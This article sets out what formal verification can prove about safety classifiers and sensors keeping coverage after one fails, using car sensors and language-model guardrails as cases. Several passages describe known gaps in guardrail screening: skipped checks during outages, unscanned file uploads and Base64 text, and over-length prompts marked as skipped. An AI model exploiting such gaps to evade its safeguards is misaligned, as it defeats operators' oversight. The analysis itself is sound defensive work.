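# Proofs that safety classifiers have no blind spots after a sensor fails: what formal verification can and cannot establish

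## Safety classifiers, sensors and formal proof

A safety classifier is a program that scores an input and flags it as hazardous when the score passes a threshold. Carmakers use them to detect pedestrians and other obstacles in vehicle sensor data. Companies that offer language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) use them to screen users' prompts and the models' replies. Classifiers used this way are also called guardrail classifiers. Engineers who worry about a broken sensor or a faulty classifier install more than one, hoping that a second will catch what the first no longer does.

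A no-blind-spot guarantee is a mathematical claim that, for every hazard in a defined set, at least one working detector still flags it after any single sensor has failed. Formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs, has methods for establishing such claims. How far the proof applies to a real car or chatbot depends on its premises, several of which are not mathematical.

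### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes a prompt filter that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to compute a harm probability *p* between 0 and 1. The filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold τ, which the operator chooses. Setting τ at 0.50 blocks fewer harmless prompts than setting it at 0.03, but lets some harmful ones through.

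A classifier can miss a hazard (a false negative) or flag something harmless (a false positive). A question about how to "kill" a computer process is a typical trigger for a false positive. The classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set built around alarming words in innocent contexts.

Commercial operators make the same trade-off. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a screening service with three sensitivity settings. Google recommends the least sensitive setting where uninterrupted use matters most, and advises against the most sensitive one for general content because it would block harmless material.

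Lowering a classifier's threshold can only add inputs to the set it flags. A proof that the classifier catches everything in some set therefore still holds at a lower threshold, but may not hold at a higher one. If the threshold is below every possible score, the classifier flags everything, which leaves no blind spots but makes it unusable. A no-blind-spot proof covers only missed hazards, so false alarms must be measured separately.

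Weast (2020), writing at Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, describes automated vehicles as usually equipped with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), with overlapping coverage all round the car. He treats missed objects as the main danger. He expects false alarms, which make the car brake or swerve for nothing, to be uncomfortable but harmless so long as other drivers keep a safe distance. That condition is optimistic, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), points out that emergency braking may itself be unsafe on a highway.

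Their survey also explains why a sensor is not enough without a classifier. A laser signal can show that something is ahead, but not whether it is a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, or a moving vehicle, for which it should only slow down a little. A car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Raw pixel values from a camera also can't guide braking until a classifier has interpreted them.

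### Detectors, hazard sets and blind spots

The unit of analysis is the detector, which is one sensor together with the classifier that processes its output. The hazard set, *H*, contains the inputs or situations that the system must flag according to the proof. Each detector has a detection region (*D*₁, *D*₂ and so on), the set of inputs it flags when it works. A blind spot is a member of *H* that lies outside the detection region of every working detector.

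A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a car has three detectors and its designers list three hazards.

| Hazard | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in daylight | flags | flags | flags |
| Pedestrian in the dark | misses | flags | flags |
| Pedestrian in thick fog | misses | flags | misses |

There is no blind spot when all three detectors work, or when only the camera or only the lidar fails. If the radar fails, the pedestrian in fog becomes a blind spot, even though the other two detectors still work. If the designers had left fog off their list, the car with the failed radar would by definition have no blind spot, but the pedestrian would be in just as much danger.

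A design that merges the data from all its sensors counts as one detector in a no-blind-spot proof, however many sensors it has. In the traditional design Weast describes, software merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings and relies on all three to get it right, so mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole picture. He prefers a design in which one channel could drive the car on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, so that either can carry on without the other.

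### Sensor failure when the input is text

A text classifier counts as a detector, though it has no physical sensor. The text it receives serves as its "sensor", which fails when that text is missing, incomplete or garbled.

The classifier may be offline. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, if the screening service is temporarily unreachable or hits an internal error, the platform skips the screening step and continues to process the request. Nothing looks different to the user when this happens, and Google acknowledges that skipping the step can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

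Some traffic never reaches the classifier, even when it is running. In the same integration, Model Armor does not screen prompts that contain documents or file uploads such as PDFs. Customers who want those checked must call the service directly.

Length is another problem. Model Armor's filters for dangerous content and for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules) have a limit of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 characters by Google's estimate of four characters per token. When a text exceeds the limit and the filter has found nothing, Google Cloud specifies that the filter returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" rather than "NO_MATCH_FOUND". The distinction is useful only if the software that receives the result acts on it. A program that treats everything except a match as a pass will accept the long text.

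Some gaps of this kind are permanent limits rather than failures. Model Armor does not decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, and it judges each prompt without regard to the earlier conversation. These limits belong in the description of the detection region, whereas an outage is a temporary departure from that description. Ferreira and colleagues similarly separate hardware defects in cameras, such as dead pixels, from changes in the outside world, such as snow or nightfall, even though both degrade the image. Separating permanent limits from outages matters because a no-blind-spot proof allows for only one failure. If an engineer counts a permanent gap as that failure, the proof no longer covers an outage, and if the engineer leaves the gap out entirely, the proof describes a detector with better coverage than the one installed.

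Several text detectors can also run side by side. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Azure OpenAI service passes both the prompt and the model's reply through an ensemble of classification models. Whether these count as separate detectors depends on what they share, since a corrupted prompt reaches every classifier that reads it.

### Testing and proof

Engineers usually test a classifier by running it on collected examples and counting the errors. For guardrail classifiers, they also hire people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. Both methods cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming can show that the attempted attacks failed, but not that every possible attack would fail.

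A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has thought of. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the task in one line:

∀*x* ∈ *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*))

The specification is the exact statement to prove, which has the form "for every input *x* in the set *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) has the property ψ." *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. For a safety classifier, the input condition picks out the hazards the classifier must catch, and the output condition requires a score above the threshold. A verifier is a program that checks the network against the specification. It produces either a certificate, which is a checkable result showing that the output condition holds whenever the input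 condition does, or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the specification.

A toy classifier shows how one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Let the score be 2*a* + *b*, and let the hazards be all inputs with *a* between 0.4 and 1 and *b* between 0.3 and 1. The score rises with both numbers, so its lowest value is 1.1, at the corner *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.3. If the threshold is 1.0, this proves that the classifier flags every hazard. If the threshold is 1.2, the corner is a counterexample, and the classifier misses a small triangle of hazards there, about 0.6% of the region. A tester who drew 100 inputs at random from the region would have about a 55% chance of finding no missed hazards.

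Kezins and colleagues found a gap of this sort in three trained classifiers they built for toxic text. They set the threshold low enough to catch every harmful example in their evaluation set, but their verifier still found points inside the stated harmful region that scored below it. This refutes the claim that the classifiers flag the whole region, but it does not demonstrate an attack, because the region consists of points in each network's internal representation and the researchers could not turn the missed points back into prompts.

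Verifiers can be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier may also return "unknown". Many do so because they check a larger, simpler set that contains all the network's possible outputs, which takes less computation than finding the exact set. If everything in the larger set meets the specification, so does every output the network can produce. If something in the larger set violates the specification, the network may never produce that output, so the check alone is inconclusive, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains.

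For safety, an unsound verifier is much worse than an incomplete one, because it can certify unsafe systems, whereas an incomplete verifier wastes effort on safe ones. The scoring in the field's annual competition roughly reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer in either direction loses 150. Even a complete verifier may not reach an answer in practice. The makers of PyRAT, one of the tools described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), promise a definite verdict for a common class of networks "given enough time", which may be more time than is available.

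### The claim as an argument with five premises

The argument that there are no blind spots is deductive and rests on five premises. It concludes that, after any single failure, at least one working detector flags each member of the hazard set.

1. The hazard set is correctly defined. For a factory robot that must not hit people, Ferreira and colleagues show that engineers can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. Few hazards translate so easily. Kezins and colleagues observe that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification in text, and Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, count missing specifications among the main reasons why machine-learning models are unlikely to reach the reliability of the best conventional software.
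2. Each detector flags its whole region. Verifiers for neural networks address this premise, though Szász and colleagues prove that a certificate for the network on paper need not hold for the network as deployed.
3. The regions overlap enough. In the invented example they did not, because only the radar covered fog. The theorem on coverage after one sensor is lost states exactly how much overlap is enough.
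4. A failed detector behaves as modelled. A detector that goes quiet is one thing. A radar that large metal plates in the road have confused, to take Weast's example, may instead report things that are not there.
5. At most one detector fails at a time. This is an assumption about the world, and a single power cut or software update can break it.

Mathematics can settle the third premise once the regions are known, and much of the second. Support for the other premises has to come from hazard analysis, failure records and knowledge of how the parts are wired together. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true by luck, but the argument no longer supports it.

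The conclusion is therefore at most as certain as the weakest premise, and often a little less. If an engineer is 95% confident in each of the five premises, her confidence that all five are true cannot exceed 95%. It is about 77% if her doubts are independent, and 75% in the worst case. If she is only 60% confident that the hazard set is right, her confidence in all five cannot exceed 60%, and no certificate for the classifiers will raise that limit.

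## The theorem on coverage after one sensor is lost

Designers of sensor networks usually guard against failures by having at least *k* sensors cover every point, so that up to *k* − 1 of them can fail and one will still report the event (Erlebach, Grant and Kammer, 2011, *Maximising Lifetime for Fault-Tolerant Target Coverage in Sensor Networks*). The theorem on safety classifiers applies the same reasoning, with detectors in place of sensors and hazards in place of points. Nobody appears to have published it in exactly this form for classifiers that guard language models, so the statement below is a reconstruction.

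### Statement and proof

Take a system with *n* detectors, detection regions *D*₁ to *D*ₙ and a hazard set *H*. Assume that a failed detector falls silent, which means that it flags nothing while the others carry on as before. Assume also that one alarm suffices, so the system responds as soon as any working detector flags the input. (Detectors that give false reports, and alarm rules that wait for a second vote, require more overlap.)

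Under these assumptions, losing any single sensor creates no blind spot if and only if the hazard set has double coverage, meaning that every hazard lies in at least two detection regions.

To prove the "if" part, suppose the hazard set has double coverage. At least two detectors then flag each hazard when they work, so if any one detector fails, at least one other still flags it. For the "only if" part, suppose some hazard lies in fewer than two detection regions. If it lies in none, it is a blind spot before any detector fails. If it lies in exactly one, it becomes a blind spot when that detector fails.

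The argument extends to *f* failures, but every hazard must then lie in at least *f* + 1 detectors' regions. If more than *f* detectors flag a hazard, at least one of them still works after *f* failures. If *f* or fewer flag it, the hazard goes undetected when those detectors fail. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses a similar fact about monitors, which are programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions. If at most *f* monitors can be wrong, any *f* + 1 of them include a sound one. A sound monitor in that model is right about every action, but a working detector still misses hazards outside its region, so the detectors must be counted separately for each hazard.

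Some hazards can be detected only from a combination of signals. Erlebach and colleagues give the example of a fire that a network detects from smoke and high temperature together. Each signal then needs its own double coverage. A spot with two heat sensors and one smoke sensor lacks this coverage, because the network can't detect a fire there if the smoke sensor is lost.

The theorem's proof is a simple counting argument. The difficulty is in justifying its premises, including the choice of hazards and the assumption that at most one sensor fails.

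### Four detectors and six hazards

In the following invented system, each of the six possible pairs of detectors is responsible for one hazard.

| Hazard | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flags | flags | misses | misses |
| 2 | flags | misses | flags | misses |
| 3 | flags | misses | misses | flags |
| 4 | misses | flags | flags | misses |
| 5 | misses | flags | misses | flags |
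| 6 | misses | misses | flags | flags |

Each detector detects three hazards, and each hazard has two detectors. If A fails, B still flags hazard 1, C flags hazard 2 and D flags hazard 3, while the other hazards never depended on A. If any two detectors fail, exactly one hazard goes undetected. For A and B, it is hazard 1.

Redundancy often means a complete spare system, like the two channels in Weast's preferred vehicle design, either of which could drive the car alone. Double coverage is a weaker requirement, and the four detectors in the table meet it even though they cannot be split into two complete systems. For example, if A and B form one system and C and D the other, the first misses hazard 6 and the second misses hazard 1. Splitting them one against three is worse, because any single detector misses three of the six hazards.

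*Sentry selection in wireless networks* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2010) studies when such a split is possible. The aim is to save battery power, because groups of sensors that can each watch the whole area can take turns switching off. The table is one case of a general construction in the paper, which shows that overlap alone does not guarantee a split. Switching off any two of the four detectors leaves a hazard unwatched. Switching off one leaves every hazard watched, but three hazards then depend on a single detector each until the fourth is back on.

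If any one of the table's twelve "flags" entries is wrong, some hazard has only one detector and the guarantee is false.

### How to check the condition

For a finite table, an engineer can check double coverage by counting the "flags" entries in each row, or by deleting one detector's column at a time and confirming that every row still has at least one "flags" entry. The two checks are equivalent, but the second lets any software that tests for single coverage test for double coverage in *n* runs, one per detector.

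A hazard set, such as every position where a pedestrian might stand in a car park, may be infinite. Suppose each sensor detects everything within a fixed distance, so its detection region is a disc. Huang and Tseng (2005), in *The Coverage Problem in a Wireless Sensor Network*, point out that the edges of the discs divide the area into sub-regions, and that the same sensors cover every point in a given sub-region. This reduces infinitely many positions to a finite table with one row per sub-region. The number of rows grows at most with the square of the number of sensors, but calculating the sub-regions can be difficult.

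The boundary-crossing lemma, which Balister and colleagues prove in a general form, avoids that calculation. It applies to discs of equal radius that do not include their edges. A crossing is a point where the edges of two discs meet inside the area, or where a disc's edge meets the area's outer boundary. If at least one crossing exists and every crossing lies inside at least *k* discs, then every point of the area does too. For double coverage, each crossing must therefore lie inside at least two discs other than those whose edges pass through it.

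The reason is that any gap in coverage would have corners. Suppose some patch of the area lay in fewer than *k* discs. Its outline would consist of arcs of circles and perhaps parts of the area's boundary, and a corner of that outline would be a crossing. Any disc containing the corner would also contain the part of the patch right beside it, so the corner too would lie in fewer than *k* discs. This contradicts the assumption that every crossing lies in at least *k* discs.

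A patch whose outline has no corners needs a separate argument, which uses the lemma's other conditions to rule it out. Without equal radii, two small discs could cross inside a large one, and both crossings would pass the test for single coverage even if nothing covered the area outside the large disc. Without the requirement of at least one crossing, a single disc that covered the whole area would pass for any *k*, because there would be no crossings to check.

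The edges of ten discs cross one another at no more than 90 points and cross the sides of a square area at no more than 80. An engineer can therefore settle the question for every point in the square by checking only these crossings, at most 170 in total.

Huang and Tseng offer a different test, which goes around each circle and checks whether every part of it inside the area is within range of at least *k* other sensors. It works for discs of different sizes, provided that at least one circle passes through the area. It is also faster on large networks. Its running time grows in proportion to *nd* log *d*, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours any sensor has, compared with *n*³ for a method that checks crossings. Two sensors in the same place need separate handling, which matters because the simplest way to add redundancy is to mount a spare beside the original. Huang and Tseng ignore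 one of the two during the test and add its coverage back afterwards.

Classifiers seldom have detection regions as simple as discs. If formulas describe the regions, an engineer can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, to look for a member of *H* that lies in at most one detection region. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no such member exists, so the hazard set has double coverage. If the result is "satisfiable", such a member exists, and the solver can usually supply it.

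Certificates for individual guardrail classifiers, like those Kezins and colleagues sought, would not by themselves prove double coverage. Each certificate would cover a region in one network's internal representation, and the regions for two networks may not correspond to the same texts. A proof of double coverage has to describe all the detection regions in terms of the same inputs.

Approximate descriptions are acceptable if each stated detection region lies within the real one and the stated hazard set contains the real one. A successful check then still proves the guarantee. If a stated detection region is too large or the stated hazard set is too small, the guarantee may not hold even when the check succeeds.

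### What it costs to cover every point twice

Buying a second copy of every detector in a set that covers all the hazards gives double coverage at twice the price, although identical copies are likely to share weaknesses. A better arrangement can cost much less. In the four-detector example, any three detectors cover all six hazards, and adding the fourth covers each hazard twice.

Double coverage can require even less additional detection area in big networks. Balister and colleagues cite a theorem by Hall on sensors scattered at random over a large area. For around a million sensors, its formula implies that each one needs a detection area only about 15% larger for double coverage than for single coverage. The result shows that double coverage need not require twice the detection area, though a car with a handful of sensors is far from that setting.

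Finding the cheapest arrangement is NP-hard even for single coverage. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Erlebach and colleagues reported in 2011 that the best efficient method for single coverage with equal discs could guarantee a cost of little more than four times the minimum. Their own method for double coverage guaranteed little more than six times the minimum for that problem. These ratios limit how far each method's cost can exceed the minimum for its own problem, so they do not show how much more double coverage costs than single coverage.

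Roads are an easier case because the sensors stand in a line. *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* (2019) derives the sensor range needed for full coverage from the spacing of the pylons that carry the sensors. The same formulas apply to double coverage with the spacing doubled, because if the range would suffice with every other pylon removed, the odd-numbered and even-numbered pylons each cover the whole road. According to the paper, radar available at the time could readily provide even multiple coverage.

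Designers who minimise the number of sensors may remove the overlap that the theorem requires. In *Optimal Placement of Roadside Infrastructure Sensors towards Safer Autonomous Vehicle Deployments* (2021), an optimiser selects a small set of sensors that still covers every target point, but the redundancy at a particular point may fall sharply. The paper measures redundancy by mean and median coverage, neither of which can establish the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the minimum. In the earlier car example, three detectors flag the pedestrian in daylight, two in the dark and one in fog. The mean and the median are both two, yet losing the radar creates a blind spot in fog.

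Tests on text classifiers can lead to the same mistake. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measures how well combinations of classifiers detect changes in the kind of text a system receives, where a combination raises an alarm if any of its classifiers detects one. The best single classifier caught 46 of 49 changes, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. Since neither member of the pair caught more than 46 alone, the pair would lose at least two detections if either failed. A third classifier that also caught those changes would protect against that loss, even though it adds nothing to the total while all three work.

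Adding detectors also adds false alarms when a single alarm is enough to flag an input. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless inputs, together they wrongly flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their errors overlap, and about 14% if the errors are independent. Raising the thresholds would lower the false alarm rate but also shrink the detection regions, which might destroy the double coverage.

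### The guarantee in full, and weaker claims that resemble it

In symbols, the guarantee for a single failure is:

∀*j* ∈ {1, …, *n*} ∀*h* ∈ *H* ∃*i* ≠ *j* : *h* ∈ *D*ᵢ

For every detector *j* that might fail and every hazard *h*, there is some other detector *i* whose region contains *h*. The two "for every" clauses can be swapped without changing the meaning, but the "there is" clause has to come after both, because the choice of *i* may depend on which detector failed and which hazard is present. Moving it before the hazard clause gives "whichever detector fails, some other detector covers every hazard". This claim is much stronger, and it is false for the four-detector system, where no detector covers more than three hazards.

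Replacing "every hazard" with "most hazards" weakens the guarantee more than it may seem to. Suppose a system with four detectors still detects 99% of 1,000 hazards after any single failure. Each failure may hide a different ten hazards, so as many as 40 could each depend on a single detector. *Efficient and robust Sensor Placement in Complex Environments* (2023) justifies overlapping sensors on the grounds that the full environment could still be observed when one fails. But the problem it solves requires only that at least *k* sensors cover a chosen fraction of the space, less than the whole, and the remainder could include the doorway through which people enter.

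The claim "each hazard is usually seen" replaces the worst case with a probability. A hazard that only one detector flags is usually seen if that detector works 99.9% of the time, but it goes unseen when the detector fails. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails on generative AI, bounds the probability that all the layers fail together. If two layers fail independently, each with probability at most 1%, the bound is 0.01%. Without independence, the probability could be as high as 1%.

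Probabilistic claims have one advantage over the single-failure theorem, which is that they can account for two sensors failing at once, a case where the theorem gives no guarantee. In *Optimal one-dimensional coverage by unreliable sensors*, Frasca, Garin and colleagues (2014) give each sensor a chance of failing and look for the placement that minimises the expected value of the largest distance from any point to the nearest working sensor. Their model sets no limit on how many sensors fail.

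## What the proof assumes about what each sensor can detect

The theorem takes the detection regions as given. To apply it, an engineer needs a sensor model, which describes the inputs each detector flags when it works. The choice of model can greatly change the number of detectors needed. For inputs that consist of 768 numbers, 769 detectors are enough under a generous model to leave no blind spot when any one of them fails. If each detector flags an input only when the signal is reasonably clear, the number needed rises above 10¹⁴.

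### The disc model and its limits

Huang and Tseng's test relies on the disc model, in which a sensor detects everything within a fixed radius and nothing beyond it. This model fails when detection also depends on target size, weather or occlusion (one object hiding another).

A sensor's detection radius depends on the target. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a target that reflects a sixteenth as much of the signal is detectable only half as far away. Suppose radars stand every 100 metres along a road and detect lorries up to 120 metres away. A lorry anywhere on the road is then within range of at least two radars. But if the range for pedestrians is 60 metres, a pedestrian less than 40 metres from one radar is out of range of all the others, so the installation does not have double coverage for pedestrians.

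Fog and heavy rain scatter light and shorten the range of cameras and lidar, so a radius measured on a clear day is too large in fog. Engineers can allow for both target size and weather by using the radius for the smallest target in the worst conditions in the hazard set. The proof then remains valid, but the system needs more sensors.

Occlusion is harder to allow for, because a shipping container beside a junction hides whatever is behind it, however close it is to the sensor. A hidden vehicle may be inside the discs of both a car's roof-mounted camera and lidar, which counts as double coverage even though neither can detect it. Sensors elsewhere, such as on roadside pylons, may detect what is behind the container, but engineers then have to calculate coverage from lines of sight, which change whenever a lorry passes.

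### Planning for vehicles that the sensors cannot see

Set-based verification does not require the sensors to see every hazard. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, assume that another vehicle may be hidden anywhere the sensors cannot see, including beyond their range. The car may proceed only if no such vehicle could get in its way.

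The software outlines the area that the sensors can currently see and finds the edges where hidden traffic could enter the car's path. At each edge it places one imaginary vehicle. In the experiments, this vehicle could be anywhere along the edge, with a heading up to 22.5 degrees either way and any speed from zero to 110% of the limit. The software then calculates an area containing everywhere the vehicle could reach in the next 2.25 seconds, given limits on its acceleration. If this area is larger than the area the vehicle could actually reach, the car drives more cautiously than it needs to, but the proof still holds.

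Each plan combines a short stretch of intended driving with an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a full stop. The car adopts a plan only if the plan avoids every area that other vehicles could reach. If no new plan passes this check, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the previous plan, which has already passed. A car that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one available.

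Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in simulation at a T-junction where a container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about two metres from merging. Without the method, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then detected another vehicle and braked as hard as it could, but too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted in time. With the method, the car slowed down before it could detect the other vehicle and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 metres per second.

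This guarantee rests on its own assumptions. The simulated sensor had perfect perception up to 50 metres in every direction, and the method also needs an accurate map and an accurate position for the car. The method disregards hidden traffic in lanes that must give way, so the guarantee does not cover a hidden driver who fails to give way. It also does not cover a hidden driver who exceeds the speed limit by more than 10%. The imaginary vehicles follow lanes, so a child who runs out from behind the container is not covered either.

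In principle, the same approach could deal with a lost sensor. The car would treat the area that only this sensor covered as unseen and slow down, so it would not need double coverage there. However, it would have to detect the failure. The closest equivalent for text is to block any message that the classifier could not process in full, for instance when Google's Model Armor skips a filter because the text is too long.

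### Detectors as directions

Text has no physical distance, so a text classifier needs a different kind of model. Many classifiers represent the input as a list of *n* numbers, called features. The simplest model treats an ordinary harmless input as the origin of an *n*-dimensional space and a hazard as a departure from it in some direction. Each detector also has a direction, and its reading is the inner product of the two directions, calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

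For example, a detector with the direction (2, 1) computes 2*a* + *b* for a hazard at (*a*, *b*). A hazard at (1, 0) gives a reading of 2, and one at (−1, 0) gives −2. A hazard at (−1, 2) gives zero because it is at right angles to the detector's direction, and so does any other hazard on the line through that point and the origin.

Some detectors react to a signal of either sign, like an alarm that sounds when a room is unusually hot or unusually cold. Such a two-sided detector misses only hazards at right angles to its direction. With two-sided detectors, *n* + 1 directions are enough to survive one loss, provided they are in general position, which here means that no *n* of them lie in the same hyperplane. A hyperplane is a flat surface through the origin with one dimension fewer than the whole space, such as a line in the plane. After one loss, the *n* remaining directions do not all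 lie in one hyperplane, so no hazard is at right angles to all of them.

Fewer detectors are not enough, because if there are only *n*, losing one leaves *n* − 1. These always lie in some hyperplane, and a hazard at right angles to it produces no reading. The same blind direction occurs in signal transmission. Mondal, Verma and Mohapatra (2025) point out in *Robustness of infinite frames and Besselian structures* that when the surviving measurements no longer span the space, some nonzero signal is at right angles to all of them, so the receiver cannot reconstruct it.

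### Detectors that react to only one sign

A safety classifier is a one-sided detector because it flags only high scores. Even if any positive reading counts as a detection, each detector covers only an open half-space, the set of points strictly on one side of a hyperplane. Double coverage therefore requires every open half-space whose boundary passes through the origin to contain at least two detector directions.

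This takes at least *n* + 3 detectors. Any *n* − 1 of the detector directions lie in some hyperplane through the origin. A hazard perpendicular to that hyperplane produces a reading of zero on those *n* − 1 detectors, so at least two others must lie strictly on the hazard's side. For the opposite hazard, at least two more must lie strictly on the other side. The total is at least (*n* − 1) + 2 + 2 = *n* + 3.

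In the plane, the minimum is five detectors, so four that point north, east, south and west are not enough. A hazard due east gets a positive reading only from the east detector, because the north and south detectors are at right angles to it and the west detector points the other way. If the east detector fails, nothing flags that hazard.

Five evenly spaced directions work. They are 72 degrees apart. An open half-plane spans 180 degrees, more than two of these gaps, so it contains at least two of the directions. When one detector fails, it leaves a 144-degree gap. A hazard in the middle of that gap is 72 degrees from the detector on either side, and both still give a positive reading.

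The arrangement of the detectors matters as well as their number. Three dimensions require at least six detectors, but six that point up, down, north, south, east and west fail for the same reason as the four in the plane. A lemma by the mathematician David Gale, which *A Generalization of Gale's lemma* (2016) extends, shows that *n* + 3 well-chosen directions are always enough in *n* dimensions. One way to choose them is to take *n* + 3 points along the curve (1, *t*, *t*², …, *t*ⁿ⁻¹) and reverse the direction of every second one. For 768 features this gives 771 detectors, whereas the 1,536 detectors that point both ways along each axis would fail.

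Mathematicians call this condition positive spanning. A set of directions positively spans the space if adding non-negative multiples of them can produce every vector, which is equivalent to having at least one direction in every open half-space. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves what amounts to the coverage theorem for this model. A set still positively spans the space after any *s* losses if and only if every hazard gets a positive reading from at least *s* + 1 of its members. The paper also cites a known lower bound on the size of such a set, which is *n* + 3 for one loss and rises by two for each further loss. For two-sided detectors, each further loss adds only one.

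### What a realistic threshold does to the numbers

In these counts, any nonzero reading is a detection, or any positive reading if the detector is one-sided. A real detector has noise and a threshold, so it misses hazards that are almost at right angles to its direction. If the detector's direction has length 1, its reading is the hazard's strength (its distance from the origin) times the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every hazard has a strength of at least 10 and the threshold is 3, a cosine of 0.3 is always enough for detection, and hazards of strength 10 need at least that.

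The largest cosine that a set of detectors can guarantee between every hazard and at least one detector is known in optimisation as the set's cosine measure. According to *A deterministic algorithm to compute the cosine measure* (2020), it is at most 1/*n* for *n* + 1 directions in *n* dimensions. The best arrangement spreads the directions evenly, like the corners of a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in three dimensions. The worst hazard for this arrangement points directly away from one of the detectors. Because the evenly spread directions add up to zero, the hazard's cosine is −1 with that detector and 1/*n* with each of the others.

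This guarantees a cosine of 1/2 in the plane, but only about 0.0013 for 768 features, a common size for the representations inside smaller language models. The highest reading from a hazard of strength 1,000 might then be only 1.3. These figures assume that every detector works. If one of the *n* + 1 one-sided detectors fails, the remaining *n* cannot cover every direction.

Adding detectors raises the guaranteed cosine only slowly. The usual set of 2*n* directions, which point both ways along each axis, guarantees a cosine of 1/√*n*. *On the computation of the cosine measure in high dimensions* (2025) gives this as the maximum for positive bases of that size (sets that positively span the space but would not if any member were removed). For 768 features, these 1,536 detectors guarantee a cosine of about 0.036. If one of 769 two-sided detectors fails, the remaining 768 also guarantee at most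 0.036.

*Using orthogonally structured positive bases for constructing positive k-spanning sets* (Hare, Jarry-Bolduc and colleagues, 2023) extends the cosine measure to sets that lose members. With *k* = 2, its *k*-cosine measure is the cosine that a set still guarantees after losing any one member. For five evenly spaced directions in the plane, this is the cosine of 72 degrees, or about 0.31. The paper also shows that a set combined with a rotated copy of itself guarantees, after any single loss, at least the cosine of the original set, because the loss affects only one of the two copies. The rotation lets the second copy add different detectors instead of identical spares. For 768 features, this method uses 3,072 detectors and guarantees a cosine of 0.036 after any single loss.

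Reaching a cosine of 0.3 in that space takes far more detectors. Each possible hazard direction is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. A detector that responds only when the cosine is at least *c* covers a cap around its own direction. Joining the cap to the centre of the sphere makes a solid cone, whose share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's surface. When *c* is no more than about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − *c*²). The cap's share is therefore at most (1 − *c*²) to the power *n*/2, which is less than exp(−*nc*²/2).

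Covering every direction once therefore takes at least exp(*nc*²/2) detectors. Double coverage takes at least twice as many, because the caps must cover the whole surface twice.

| Cosine needed (768 features) | Minimum for single coverage | Minimum for double coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 4.7 million | about 9.4 million |
| 0.3 | about 10¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Two-sided detectors halve these figures, since each covers two opposite caps. A required cosine of 0.3 is not especially strict, because it lets a detector flag everything within about 72.5 degrees of its direction. In the plane, five evenly spaced detectors meet that requirement even after one fails. A high-dimensional space needs more detectors because almost all directions in it are nearly at right angles to any given one.

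### Restricting the hazard set

Even if we could build 2 × 10¹⁵ detectors, the system would be useless as a safety classifier. Its hazard set would contain every direction, so it would flag all inputs that differed enough from the ordinary one, including harmless ones. A useful proof has to restrict the hazard set to a small part of the space.

The restriction can greatly reduce the number of detectors needed. If every hazard lies within 72 degrees of one known direction, two detectors pointing in that direction give double coverage at a required cosine of 0.3, however many features there are. With 768 features, the hazard set then covers less than one part in 10¹⁵ of all possible directions.

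A less extreme restriction is that hazards vary in only a few ways. Audet, Hare and Jarry-Bolduc (2024) study a cosine measure relative to a subspace, which describes how well a set of directions covers that subspace. If all the hazards lie in a 10-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, and 20 detectors point both ways along its axes, every hazard has a cosine of at least 1/√10, or about 0.316, with one of them. Two copies of this set, 40 detectors in all, are enough for double coverage at 0.3.

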